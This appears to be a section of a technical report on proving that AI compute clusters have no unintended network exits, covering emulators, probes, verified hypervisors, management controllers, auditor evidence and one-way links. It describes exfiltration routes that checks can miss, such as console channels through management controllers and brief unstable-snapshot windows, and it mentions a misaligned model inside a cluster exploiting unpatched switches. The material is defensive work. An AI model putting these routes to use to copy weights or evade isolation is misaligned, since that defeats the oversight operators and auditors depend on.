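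Emulating 5,000 devices in CrystalNet took 500 virtual machines and a few minutes of preparation, and cost about $100 an hour, according to Branscombe. At that rate, emulating a cluster with 500 switches would cost about $10 an hour. Before moving Azure data centres to new regional networks, Microsoft ran tests in CrystalNet and found more than 50 bugs in its own tools and scripts, several of which could have caused an outage.

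Emulation greatly reduces modeling errors in the control plane because the real software interprets the settings. It isn't exhaustive, since engineers still choose which failures and packets to try. But an isolation team could combine the two methods by giving the emulated switches' forwarding tables to a reachability tool, which can then check every packet.

CrystalNet can't find memory leaks or timing bugs. Because it runs on ordinary cloud servers without the physical switch chips, it also wouldn't reproduce a fault like the one involving packets with a low time-to-live. ByteDance's later emulator, Crescent, also runs manufacturers' software in containers. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues explain that it saves computing power by emulating only part of a network, relying on the repeated structure of data centres. They used past incidents to show how hard it is to decide where the emulated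 part can safely end.

### Probing the live network

A live probe is a packet sent across the real network, so it tests the software, chips, firmware and cables on its path together. Google Cloud's Connectivity Tests combines live probes with configuration analysis, which lets a user compare the predicted result with the observed one.

| Analysis | Probe | Likely meaning for an isolated cluster |
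|---|---|---|
| No path | Doesn't arrive | The results agree, for this packet |
| No path | Arrives | A device isn't following its settings, or the model is wrong |
| Path | Arrives | The cluster has a leak |
| Path | Doesn't arrive | Something outside the model blocks the packet, or the probe took a different route |

The second row is the reason to send probes after a clean result. The probes must be targeted, because random packets would rarely hit a narrow fault. The seven combinations in the example cluster are good first targets. Sending one packet for each combination from each of 1,000 machines takes only 7,000 packets, and the operator can repeat the test with IPv6 and with forged source addresses.

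The operator should check for the probes at a receiver outside the boundary, because a test that relies on replies will miss paths that carry only outbound traffic. The receiver needs a suitable address for each exit being tested, which is easy to arrange for the internet and harder for a private line.

A leak, where two machines can connect but shouldn't, can last a long time if nobody probes for it. Automated fault-finding of the kind described in *Model-Based Diagnosis* (2025) typically starts with a report of a lost connection, and a leak doesn't prompt one.

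### Hypervisors and programmable network cards

In a public cloud, software on the server or a programmable card in it often enforces a customer's ACL, because the provider can't put every customer's rules into its switches. The ACL may therefore never reach a physical switch.

In Azure, the enforced rules can be far from the written ones. Every packet from a virtual machine has to pass a policy check, which can take several hundred microseconds. *Rules Offload Engine (ROE)* (Verma, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Azure speeds this up by moving the check to a programmable network card. A compiler translates the rules into instructions for a special processor on the card. The card can handle up to 400,000 new connections a second, ten times as many as earlier software-based methods.

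A tenant's reachability tool reads the rules before the compiler translates them. If the compiler dropped a condition from a deny rule, the tool's result wouldn't change. The provider could test the card the way Google tests switches, by sending the same packets to the card and to a model of the original rules. A stronger check would turn the compiled instructions back into a formula and use a solver to compare it with the original rules, as SecGuru does with two versions of an ACL.

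Moving the rules to a card also improves security. A program that takes over the server's operating system can switch off a firewall running there, but it doesn't automatically control a card with its own processor and administrators.

The hypervisor has to isolate virtual machines that share a server. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which a program escapes from its container or virtual machine into the server that runs it or into a neighbour's memory. In the example cluster, a program that escaped from a GPU machine could use a neighbouring machine's internet connection without sending a packet through the GPU subnet. If an accelerator's memory isn't cleared properly between jobs, the next tenant may also be able to read data left by the previous job.

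An operator can avoid most of these problems by renting or owning whole servers, so that no other tenant shares the hardware. If servers are shared, the evidence has to come from the provider.

### What AWS proved about its hypervisor

AWS offers the most rigorous evidence of this kind. In June 2026 it made the Nitro Isolation Engine available on all its machines with Graviton5 processors. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Formal verification here means that a computer has checked a mathematical proof about the program's code.

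Most of the hypervisor isn't part of the proof. AWS moved the job of separating virtual machines into a small program, the isolation engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and where to run them, but it must send any operation that touches a customer's memory or processor state to the engine, which checks each request before carrying it out. A bug outside the engine therefore shouldn't let one customer read another's data.

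AWS proved that the verified operations match their specification and always finish, without runtime errors or unsafe uses of memory. It also proved that other machines can't read or alter a virtual machine's private data. Proving that nobody can read the data requires a precise definition of secrecy, and AWS uses one called noninterference:

```
s ≈ t   IMPLIES   step(s) ≈ step(t)
```

Here s and t are two possible states of the whole system, and "≈" means that an observer can't tell them apart. If the observer can't distinguish the states before an operation, the same must be true afterwards.

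Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with a machine that has one public and one private register. Suppose the public register contains 0 in both states, while the private one contains 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The observer sees no difference. Now the machine runs this program:

```
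if private = 1 then public := 1
```

The public register stays 0 in the first case but becomes 1 in the second. The observer has learned the private value without reading it, so the program breaks the rule. The real proof allows exceptions for information that a virtual machine is permitted to reveal.

The proof has grown since AWS announced it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, put it at about 260,000 lines and described it as covering all operations. By 2026 it had about 330,000 lines, but Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe its coverage more narrowly. They say it covers power management, the core operations for managing virtual machines, and part of the handling of certain errors, but not yet PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller.

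The gap in PCI coverage matters for AI clusters because accelerators and network cards normally connect to a server through PCI. The first machines with the engine, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose and use AWS's own processor, so the proof provides little evidence yet about a typical GPU server.

The proof also concerns the engine's ability to keep one virtual machine out of another's memory, whereas a reachability tool checks network isolation. In its published descriptions of the proof, AWS doesn't claim that security groups or routes work correctly, and separate hardware handles networking in its design. An auditor could accept the whole proof and still need evidence that the network card drops the packets it should.

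Like every proof about software, this one has assumptions, including that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. *What the Proofs Assume*, which covers the earlier verified operating system kernel seL4, warns that a proof can't give absolute guarantees about the physical world. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, so an auditor may eventually be able to check both instead of relying on AWS's description.

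### Firmware and management controllers

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware threats among the most significant for AI data centres. Firmware is the built-in software of components such as network cards, GPUs and storage controllers. It runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall or even a disk replacement.

A server can check its firmware each time it starts. In AWS's servers, a security chip releases the keys for the next stage of startup only if the firmware is unchanged. AWS immediately removes an altered server from service, according to its paper *The components of the Nitro System*. The check detects tampering but not flaws in the approved version. AWS has also applied formal methods to the startup code, because faulty code could make the check unreliable.

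Management controllers need special attention because they have powerful firmware and their own network. They run independently of the server's operating system, control how the server boots, and report temperatures, power use and fan speeds. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, and ways to move from the controller into the server.

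Data could also leave a cluster through these controllers, though most discussion of them concerns attackers getting in. A program on a GPU server might pass data to the server's controller, which could send it over the out-of-band network. In NVIDIA's 2025 design, that network has routes to the owner's wider network.

A reachability query that starts from 10.20.0.0/16 won't find this path. The controller has its own address, and its connection to the server is on the motherboard, so that connection doesn't appear in any switch configuration. The tool's model omits the controllers and the out-of-band switches unless someone adds them to the snapshot. AWS's and Azure's customer tools can't find the path either, because the provider runs the management network and the tenant's settings don't describe it.

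Many controllers let administrators watch a server's text console remotely, so a program with enough access to write to that console can send data out without attacking the controller. At a common console speed of 115,200 bits a second, sending a terabyte from one server would take almost three years, but 1,000 servers each sending a different part would take about a day.

An operator can include these paths by adding two rules to the ones for chains of connections:

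```
canConnect(S, M) ← controllerOf(M, S)
mayRelay(M)      ← controllerOf(M, S)
```

Under the first rule, every server can pass data to its own controller, and the second adds every controller to the list of relays. If the snapshot includes the out-of-band switches, the tool can report any chain from a GPU machine through its controller to the outside.

The verifier will probably report many chains at first. The operator can remove most of them by blocking traffic between controllers and allowing connections only from a few management stations. Replies to those stations still carry data, so the stations must also be inside the boundary, with no route to the owner's wider network. This is inconvenient for administrators used to working from their desks.

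Monitoring is a useful second defence here. Controllers mostly send short status readings, so a long transfer from one should be much easier to notice than the same transfer on a busy storage network. The console example would be harder to catch, because each server sends little data and administrators also use consoles.

### Cables, radio and side channels

A snapshot's list of links may be wrong if someone has plugged a cable into the wrong port or connected a device that appears in no record. Correctly connected cables and ports can also malfunction. One of the hardware faults that SwitchV found was a port that dropped packets at a certain speed because of electrical interference.

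Switches can report the neighbours they detect, and a program can compare these reports with the planned layout. That catches most accidental errors, but a hidden device can stay silent or imitate the expected neighbour. Switching off every unused port helps, and so does tracing the cables at the boundary by hand. Neither would reveal a device with its own radio link that someone has attached directly to a server. Nevo reproduces a RAND list of attacks that includes the malicious placement of portable devices. Finding such a device requires searching the room or scanning for radio signals.

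Information can leak without a link through a side channel, an indirect effect such as how long an operation takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password character by character.

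Programs on the same processor can affect each other's timing through shared parts, such as caches (small, fast memories). In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) say that ordinary hardware and operating systems isolate programs too weakly to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. They argue that suitable hardware can provide stronger isolation and that engineers can verify this isolation.

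AWS avoids sharing processor hardware between customers' virtual machines. They never use the same core at the same time, and with one older exception they never share the two caches closest to it. Some sizes of machine can share parts of the last-level cache, though not simultaneously. A customer can avoid that by choosing a large enough machine or renting a whole server.

A greater concern for an isolated cluster is that two cooperating programs, one inside and one outside, could communicate through a shared component. A noninterference proof rules out such communication only through effects that its model includes, so an auditor should check whether the model's observer can measure time.

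Equipment also gives off radio waves and other emissions that vary with what it is doing. Nevo lists these emissions among the threats to AI systems, and recommends that the US government help manufacturers build emission controls into standard hardware. Network settings don't affect them. The practical defences are shielding and distance, and checking these takes instruments and specialists.

### Whether a configuration proof is still worth having

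Equipment can fail in many ways, and Branscombe reports that formal verification is less useful than people might expect because it assumes that devices work correctly. The usual reply is that configuration mistakes are more common than equipment faults, so it makes sense to eliminate them first.

The best figures on the causes of cloud outages come from Microsoft, which spent two years analysing all documented outages at the major cloud providers. Software bugs, mostly in the software and firmware of routers and switches, caused 36% of the significant incidents, and hardware failures caused 29%. Configuration errors such as missing ACLs caused 27%, and typing mistakes and similar human errors caused 6%. Software and hardware together caused about twice as many incidents as configuration and human errors.

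But outages are a poor guide to what causes leaks. A broken switch usually stops traffic, which keeps data in, unless the traffic moves to a backup path with weaker rules. A forgotten route lets data out without breaking anything, so it would never appear in a list of outages. Settings probably cause more than 27% of leaks, although how much more can't be estimated from these figures.

Dak Albab and colleagues cite data from Azure and Facebook suggesting that network verification has caught so many configuration bugs that its returns may be diminishing, and that many of the remaining failures come from the switches themselves. An operator that has never verified its network probably still has many configuration bugs to find.

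Ease of exploitation is a better argument for configuration proofs than the frequency of configuration errors. Any program on a GPU machine can use a forgotten default route, but getting out through a flaw in a switch or hypervisor usually takes skill or an accident. Checking the configuration lets operators find and close the exits that require neither. This is only a start against the state-backed teams at RAND's top security levels, which can be expected to look for flaws in the equipment.

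A reachability tool can also show which equipment the isolation depends on. The operator picks one device and has the tool assume that it ignores its settings and can forward any packet over any of its links. If the query is still unsatisfiable, that device alone can't open an exit by forwarding packets wrongly. If the query becomes satisfiable, the device is worth checking with the SwitchV-style tests, probes and firmware checks.

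A laptop could test every pair of switches in a 300-switch cluster in under a day if each of the 44,850 tests took 1.7 seconds, the time Batfish took to prepare the packet sets for a data centre of 268 devices. In the example cluster, an ACL and a missing default route are two barriers in the configuration, but if both are on the same switch, a fault in that switch removes both. Putting them on separate devices from different suppliers makes it much less likely that a single bug will defeat both.

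AI strengthens the case for this kind of design. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack using it has fallen sharply since 2018, and AI lets attackers develop attacks on undisclosed flaws faster and more cheaply. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools sooner than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve a tool before deploying it across critical systems.

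Attackers may therefore routinely use equipment flaws that once took a rare specialist to find, and settings will account for less of the total risk. Isolated clusters are harder to patch because someone has to carry each firmware update across the boundary and test it before installing it. An outside attacker may have trouble reaching an unpatched switch deep inside the cluster, but a misaligned model running there would already be next to it.

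## Turning a clean result into evidence an auditor can check

An operator that runs a reachability query on its own cluster can act on the result immediately. An outside auditor has less reason to trust it, because the auditor didn't write the query or collect the snapshot, and the operator may have made a mistake or want to hide something. Companies have already used reachability results as evidence in card payments and finance, but in both cases the people relying on the results had to trust Amazon about most of what the results were based on.

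### Card payments and a hedge fund

Companies that handle payment cards must meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and assessors check that they do. Many AWS services run on AWS's ordinary networking features, and Backes and colleagues report that AWS uses Tiros to produce part of the evidence for five of the standard's requirements. Three of them (1.2, 1.3.1 and 1.3.2) restrict connections with untrusted networks and inbound traffic from the internet. The other two are 1.3.4 and part a of 1.3.7.

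Requirement 1.3.4 is the closest to cluster isolation. It bans "unauthorized traffic from the cardholder data environment to the Internet", in the wording quoted by KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI DSS Requirement 1.3.4* (2017). A company may keep the outbound connections that its business needs, as long as it documents and approves them. (The current version of the standard numbers this rule 1.3.2.)

Requirement 1.3.7 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard, v3.2.1* (2018) covers the disclosure of private addresses and routes. The assessor examines firewall and router configurations under part a, and interviews staff under part b to find out whether anyone authorised a disclosure. Only part a suits a tool, and AWS uses Tiros only for that part.

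AWS wrote the tool, ran the networks and supplied the snapshots, so an assessor who accepted the results was trusting AWS on all three. That may be good enough for an ordinary audit. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post by Amazon's chief technology officer on All Things Distributed, says that auditors traditionally aim for "reasonable assurance" and calls mathematical proof a much higher standard. But a proof that the audited company produces alone doesn't help much if the auditor's job includes catching a dishonest operator.

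Bridgewater, the hedge fund that used Tiros to look for routes out of its network, worked with AWS's consultants to build a system that checks new network designs before Bridgewater deploys them. Bridgewater wanted the answer for its own use, so it had no reason to set up the query to get a clean result. It still had to trust AWS's model of the network, and the proof covered only the design, which somebody could change after deployment.

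In an interview published by AWS (2019), Tiros developer John Backes said AWS planned to turn Tiros results into evidence customers could give their auditors. This makes the cloud provider a third party between the customer and the auditor. An AI company that owns its data centre has no such third party, because it would export the snapshot, run the tool and report the result itself.

### What the auditor has to accept

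The claim that a cluster has no unintended egress path depends on five things, and any of them could be wrong in the example cluster:

| Part of the claim | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Written intention | The list of permitted exits allows clock traffic to any address |
| Snapshot | The operator leaves out a switch that has a default route |
| Model | The tool applies a firewall rule before address translation, but the real device applies it afterwards |
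| Solver | A bug makes the solver report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution |
| Period covered | An administrator restores the default route an hour after the check |

### Writing down the intention

The operator has to draft the list of permitted exits, because it knows which services the cluster needs. The auditor should approve the list before anyone runs the query. Otherwise the operator can run the query privately, add any paths it finds to the list, and then present a clean result.

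PCI DSS offers a partial model. Version 4.0.1 requires a company to list every service, protocol and port it allows, with a business justification and an approval for each (reproduced in WithPCI's *1.2.5 All services, protocols, and ports allowed are identified, approved*). The assessor examines the list and then checks that the configuration allows nothing else.

An isolation list also needs destinations. The example cluster's original clock rule let GPU machines send UDP packets to any address in the world, yet it would fit the PCI format. Its entry would give the service (clock), protocol (UDP), port (123), reason (accurate time) and approval, but no destination.

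Turning the list into queries is also harder than it looks. Brown and colleagues found that even "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings. For isolation the operator wants the answer "no", and the four versions of "no" are very different:

| Query | What the answer "no" establishes |
|---|---|
| Can every machine in A reach every address in B? | At least one machine can't reach at least one address |
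| Can some machine in A reach every address in B? | Each machine has at least one address it can't reach |
| Can every machine in A reach some address in B? | At least one machine can't reach any address |
| Can some machine in A reach some address in B? | No machine can reach any address |

Only the last query tests isolation. If A is a set of 1,000 GPU machines and B is the internet, the first query returns "no" even when 999 of the machines have unrestricted access. Brown and colleagues add that the number of possible meanings grows quickly once packet headers and paths are considered. The isolation query has to cover every packet on every path.

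Engineers also narrow their queries to exclude results that don't interest them. Brown and colleagues give the example of packets with low-numbered source ports, which a firewall may drop even when a connection is working as intended. Excluding those ports is sensible when confirming that a service works, but in an isolation check it would hide an ACL rule that lets packets out only from low-numbered ports. The auditor therefore needs to see the exact query the tool ran, including the tool's defaults.

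A typing mistake can also produce a clean result. If the operator enters the source range as 10.200.0.0/16 instead of 10.20.0.0/16, no GPU machine has a matching address, so the query won't find a leak from any of them. The auditor can catch this with a control test. On a copy of the snapshot, the auditor restores the original clock rule and the default route, which recreates a known leak, then runs the same query. If the tool doesn't find the leak, its clean result isn't evidence that the cluster is isolated.

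### Who supplies the snapshot

A snapshot has to include every device that could carry data out. PCI DSS requires an inventory of hardware and software because companies otherwise forget components and leave them out of their security checks. An auditor can compare the snapshot with the inventory, and both with records that the network team doesn't control, such as purchase orders and maintenance contracts.

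In AWS's cloud, the operator doesn't have to handle the data. AWS explains that Tiros collects a network's settings through the same interfaces AWS offers for describing resources. An auditor with a suitable account can start the analysis and read the result directly. The auditor then has to confirm that this account contains the whole cluster, since it is easy to produce a clean result for the wrong account.

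An operator with its own switches could edit a configuration file before handing it over. The auditor can collect some of the files in person and compare them with the operator's copies, but a small sample can easily miss an altered file. If the operator has altered the file for one switch out of 300, an auditor who checks 30 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Checking every device on the boundary and sampling the rest makes more sense.

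Digital signatures would make editing harder. A switch with a security chip could use the chip's key to sign a file containing its settings, its forwarding table and a random number that the auditor has just chosen. A valid signature shows that a device holding that key signed the file after the auditor chose the number, and that nobody has changed the file since. The switch's software could still have reported the table incorrectly, so the auditor also needs evidence about the firmware.

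The result also depends on which copy of its forwarding table the switch exports. Liu, Grigoryan and Li (2020) explain that a router keeps one copy in its routing software, another in its forwarding engines and a third in the memory of its forwarding chips. The copies should match, but they may not if the router is misconfigured. On the Google switch that failed to delete a default route, a snapshot of the routing software's copy could have looked clean while the chip kept using the route. The auditor should ask for the chip's copy where the device can export it, and otherwise rely on test packets.

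### Tables that change while someone reads them

Reading all the tables in a large network takes time, and some can change before the tool finishes. Suppose an operator moves the default route from border router A to border router B, adding it to B before deleting it from A. If the tool reads B before the addition and A after the deletion, its snapshot will contain no default route, although the network had one the whole time.

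Google's *Libra* addresses this problem. In the networks it covers, each switch takes its routes from one routing process, which sends Libra a timestamped message whenever it changes a table. The processes' clocks don't agree exactly, so each timestamp may be wrong by up to some amount ε. Libra builds its snapshot like this:

```
1. Read every table, at slightly different times.
2. Apply the later changes in order of their timestamps.
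3. If no change arrives for a period of 2ε, accept the result
   as a state that the network was really in.
```

The pause works because any change that could still affect the result would have arrived by the end of it. Pauses are common because routing changes come in bursts. In one day's records from a Google data centre with a few thousand switches, more than 95% of the 28,445 changes came within 0.4 seconds of another. The network was in a stable state 99.9% of the time with an ε of 0.1 seconds, and 99.6% of the time with an ε of 10 seconds.

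The remaining 0.1% adds up to about a minute and a half a day. A program that could send data out only during those moments would escape a check of stable snapshots, and at 200 gigabits a second it could send about two terabytes a day. An isolated cluster should have far fewer routing changes than a Google data centre, and its operator can use fixed routes at the boundary to avoid the problem there.

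Libra's way of collecting snapshots is more useful for AI clusters than its way of checking them. Libra checked a test network of more than 11,000 switches in 57 seconds by dividing the work among 50 servers according to destination address. *Scaling Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing* (2024) points out that this division fails when devices rewrite headers or wrap packets inside other packets. NAT gateways rewrite headers, and VXLAN wraps packets. Libra's prototype also downloaded the tables from the network's controllers and looked up the cabling in a database, so it would have missed a switch that forwarded packets differently from its controller's tables or a cable that wasn't in the database.

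When some switches report late, a verifier must either wait or work with a mixture of old and new tables. *Flash* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding a small program to each device's routing software. The program labels every table update with a tag computed from the network conditions behind it, such as which links are working. The verifier combines only updates that have the same tag, so it never mixes tables from before and after a link failure.

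Flash can also reach some conclusions before every device has reported. A leak is certain once all the devices along one open path have reported. A clean result needs reports from enough devices to block every possible path. If each boundary device blocks everything except the permitted exits, reports from those devices are enough, and a slow switch deep inside the cluster doesn't delay the result.

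The tags are meant to match updates and don't protect against fraud. Guo and colleagues used a fast, simple hash (a short number computed from longer data) that can cover a million entries in 10 milliseconds. A dishonest operator could attach the right tag to a false table, so Flash would also need signatures. Cost shouldn't prevent an auditor from running a separate copy of the verifier. Guo and colleagues put the price of checking a network with more than 6,000 devices and 37 million rules at as little as $2.74 an hour, or about $24,000 a year.

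Xiang and colleagues note that a central verifier, which collects all the tables in one place, needs reliable connections to every device and becomes a single point of failure. In an isolated cluster, it also creates a security risk because it can communicate with every switch and has to send results outside. An attacker who took it over could use it to relay traffic across the isolation boundary. The verifier should therefore sit inside the boundary, and its reports should either be on the list of permitted exits or be taken out by hand.

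### Checking the model

Model fidelity is the hardest part for an auditor to check, because the tool's developers may have misunderstood a device or left out a feature. Running a second tool, built by another team, on the same snapshot is a good start. For an AWS network, an auditor could compare Batfish's results with Reachability Analyzer's. As with Tiros's separate encodings, the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both tools share.

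The auditor should also ask for a list of every setting and resource that the tool ignored, and for the tool's version. AWS updates Tiros as it adds networking features, so the same snapshot can give a different result a year later. Old snapshots are therefore worth keeping. If a newer version finds an open path in one, the operator learns that the cluster may have been leaking and can investigate.

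### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a solver's counterexample by tracing the packet through the settings by hand, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with no packet to trace, so the auditor has to trust the solver. Solvers are large, heavily optimized programs, and a bug in one could make a leaking cluster look isolated.

The remedy is for the solver to write out its reasoning as a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Finding the reasoning is hard, but checking it is a matter of routine. After the clock fix, with the default route still in place, the example cluster's formula boils down to three statements:

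```
1. The destination is in the storage range OR in the mirror range.   (ACL)
2. The destination is not in the storage range.                      (default route)
3. The destination is not in the mirror range.                       (default route)
```

A checker crosses out options already shown to be false. Statement 2 rules out the first option in statement 1, so the destination must be in the mirror range. That contradicts statement 3, so no packet can satisfy all three statements.

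Larger formulas need intermediate steps, and the solver records each new statement it derives. The checker tests each statement by assuming it is false and ruling out options until it reaches a contradiction. It can then use that statement in later steps. The final step is a contradiction in the formula itself. The standard format for these records is DRAT. Several independent programs can check DRAT records, and researchers have used computers to prove that some of these programs are correct.

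DRAT covers only true-or-false statements, whereas Tiros's solver, MonoSAT, also reasons about graphs. MonoSAT may conclude that no path exists when certain edges are off, and an ordinary DRAT checker has no idea what a path is. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories*, a paper written partly by Tiros's developers, solved this by defining paths in true-or-false terms:

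```
The start is reachable.
IF point i is reachable AND edge(i, j) is on, THEN point j is reachable.
```

To justify a claim that the end point is unreachable, MonoSAT lists the reachable points. The checker confirms that every edge from a listed point to an unlisted one is switched off. In the example cluster, the list includes the GPU machines, their subnet and their routing table but not the gateway, so the edge to check runs from the routing table to the gateway. A mistake in the list can make the checker reject a valid proof but can't make it accept a false claim.

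Feng and colleagues tested the method on 24 artificial network problems modelled on Tiros queries, with between 1,513 and 15,524 edges, and on 24 problems in circuit board design.

| | Network problems | All 48 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown of the solver | 14.1% | 7.41% |
| Worst slowdown | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Certificates that passed the check | 24 of 24 | 48 of 48 |

The obvious alternative is to translate the whole graph problem into true-or-false statements before solving it. Within the same one-hour limit, that approach produced checked proofs for only 11 of the 48. The new method also worked on hard queries that AWS collected from Tiros in production but can't publish. A 14% slowdown would add about 0.3 seconds to the average unreachable query in Bayless and colleagues' tests. Preparing and checking the certificate takes extra time, but the auditor can do that later on another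 machine.

The certificate proves that one formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the cluster. If the program that writes the formula leaves out a gateway, the solver can produce a valid certificate for a leaking network. An auditor can't find such an omission by reading the formula. The largest of the 10,000 customer networks that Backes and colleagues sampled needed 17,731 logical statements. Feng and colleagues' definitions of paths and number comparisons also have to be right, though these are short enough for a specialist to read.

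AWS would have to give the auditor both the formula and the certificate, because outsiders can't use Tiros directly. The auditor could then write an independent program that builds a formula from the same snapshot, and check whether that formula is also unsatisfiable.

An auditor could check Batfish's results similarly, even though Batfish doesn't use a solver for this step. Batfish ends with a set of packets for each point in the network. Without repeating Batfish's search, a small program could send those sets over every link once and confirm that no point receives a packet that isn't already in its set. If the sets also include everything the GPU machines can send, and the set outside the boundary is empty, then no packet gets out in the model.

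### The period a result covers

A clean result describes one moment, and a fast network can lose a great deal soon afterwards. The two 100-gigabit outside links in NVIDIA's 2025 design can together carry 25 gigabytes a second:

| Time an exit stays open | Data that could leave |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 25 gigabytes |
| 1 minute | 1.5 terabytes |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 terabytes |
| 1 hour | 90 terabytes |
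| 1 day | 2,160 terabytes |

An annual audit, or even a nightly check, is too slow to stop someone who opens an exit on purpose. Checking changes before they are applied can keep the exit from opening, but only if the change is submitted for checking, and an administrator who can log in to a router directly can bypass that step.

The auditor therefore has to find out who else can change the network. In a public cloud, this depends on access policies. AWS's tool Zelkova uses solvers to analyse them, as All Things Distributed describes. An auditor could use a similar tool to check whether anyone except the approved change system can attach a gateway to the cluster's VPC.

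Continuous checking catches changes that bypass the approved system. AWS's *Outbound traffic control and automated remediation of network deviations*, guidance for companies that must meet PCI DSS, recommends keeping the approved network as code, comparing the real settings with it and automatically reversing any deviation. This shortens the time an exit stays open, but not to zero, and if detection and reversal together take a minute, 1.5 terabytes can leave.

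The verifier is rarely the slow part. According to Xiang and colleagues, the best tools process a change in tens of microseconds, and only about a megabyte could leave in that time at 25 gigabytes a second. Collecting the change from the device, alerting someone and closing the exit all take longer. Capping the bandwidth of the boundary links would reduce how much data could leave during all of these delays.

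A complete log of changes is better evidence than a series of snapshots because it also covers the time between them. The auditor can start from one snapshot, apply every recorded change, and check each resulting state. If the final state doesn't match the next snapshot, the log is incomplete.

An operator could still rewrite its log before an audit. To make this detectable, it can send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the log at regular intervals, because changing an old entry would change the hash. A 32-byte hash every minute adds up to about 17 megabytes a year, which is far too little to carry a model's weights but enough to carry a password. This connection therefore also belongs on the list of permitted exits.

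### An evidence package for the example cluster

Suppose the operator of the example cluster has fixed the clock rule and deleted the GPU subnet's default route. The clock server gets the time from its own satellite receiver, so it needs no outside connection. The package mirror may contact only one software supplier, at 192.0.2.10. The list of permitted exits then has one entry, which allows TCP from 10.40.0.0/24 to 192.0.2.10 on port 443. The entry includes its purpose, software updates, and the name of the manager who approved it.

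The operator and auditor could agree on these queries in advance:

| Query | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any packet from the GPU subnet to the gateway | Unsatisfiable | The main claim |
| Any packet from the storage subnet to the gateway | Unsatisfiable | Whether saved files have an exit of their own |
| Any packet from the mirror to the outside, except by the listed exit | Unsatisfiable | Whether the mirror has other exits |
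| A new connection from outside to any machine in the cluster | Unsatisfiable | Whether replies could carry data out |
| GPU subnet to the gateway, with the ACL deleted | Unsatisfiable | Whether the missing route is enough by itself |
| GPU subnet to the gateway, with the default route restored | Unsatisfiable | Whether the ACL is enough by itself |
| GPU subnet to the gateway, with the default route and the old clock rule restored | Satisfiable | Whether the query can find a known leak |
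| A chain of connections from the GPU subnet to the outside through the mirror | Satisfiable | Whether the package admits the remaining indirect path |

The last result is awkward for the operator, but leaving it out would hide that the mirror is still a relay. The operator can remove this path by stocking the mirror in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet, which would leave the list of permitted exits empty.

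The full package would contain the following:

| Item | Contents | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The boundary, the list of exits and the approvals | Approves it before seeing any results |
| Inventory | Every device inside or on the boundary | Compares it with the snapshot and purchase records |
| Snapshot | Settings and chip tables, with timestamps and signatures | Checks the signatures, and that no table was changing at the time |
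| Queries | The eight queries in full, the tool's version and the settings it ignored | Runs them again with a second tool |
| Certificates | A proof for each unsatisfiable result, and a packet and path for each satisfiable one | Runs a separate checker on the proofs and traces the packets by hand |
| Change log | Every change since the last audit, with the result of its advance check | Replays the changes from the old snapshot to the new one |
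| Assumptions | For example, that only the mirror relays data and that the switches obey their settings | Decides which of them need other evidence |

Most of these items already exist in some form. AWS advises companies to keep the version history of the approved network and a record of every automatic correction, and Feng and colleagues have released their certificate software. The signed tables from switch chips would probably take the most new work.

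It is unclear whether any AI developer has published a package like this for a cluster. A developer would have good reason not to publish all of it, because a full snapshot would show attackers how the network is laid out. PCI DSS prohibits companies from disclosing private addresses and routes to unauthorised parties. The developer could give the auditor the whole package in confidence and publish only the queries, their results, the assumptions and a hash of the snapshot. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, but the operator couldn't later swap in a different snapshot without changing the hash.

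## Physical limits and traffic records at the cluster boundary

Even with a signed snapshot and a checked certificate, an auditor relies on the tool's model of the network. Some measures at the boundary keep working when that model is wrong, because they don't depend on routes or ACLs. They have assumptions of their own:

| Measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Reachability proof | The snapshot is complete, and the devices behave like the model |
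| One-way link | The hardware really is one-way and points the right way |
| Bandwidth limit | The data worth stealing is much larger than the data that has to leave |
| Traffic record | Every wire has a tap, and somebody checks the records |
| Output check | The checking server is honest, and the thief can't predict which answers it will check |

The physical measures protect only the links where they are installed, so a forgotten gateway next to a one-way link makes that link useless.

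### One-way links and air gaps

An ordinary fibre connection has a separate path for light in each direction, with a laser and a light sensor at both ends. A data diode has only one path, with a laser on the sending side and a sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has nothing that can produce light, so no change to a route, an ACL or a device's firmware can make it send data back.

Suppose the operator of the example cluster disconnects the package mirror from the internet and installs a diode that carries traffic only into the cluster. A machine outside downloads approved packages and sends them through the diode to the mirror. The mirror still gets daily updates, but a GPU machine can no longer use it to sneak data out in a web request. If an administrator later points a default route at the diode by mistake, the diode still won't carry packets out of the cluster.

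TCP needs replies, so it can't work across a diode. A program on the sending side has to turn each file into a one-way stream, usually with extra data that lets the receiver rebuild lost packets. A diode also doesn't check what comes in. For that, Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, where incoming data waits until it passes automated screening. People review what the screening flags.

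To get results out, the operator can carry the finished model on an encrypted drive or install a second diode that points outwards. An outward diode keeps outsiders from sending commands in, but it doesn't prevent theft. At 10 gigabits a second, it would carry a terabyte of weights out in about 13 minutes.

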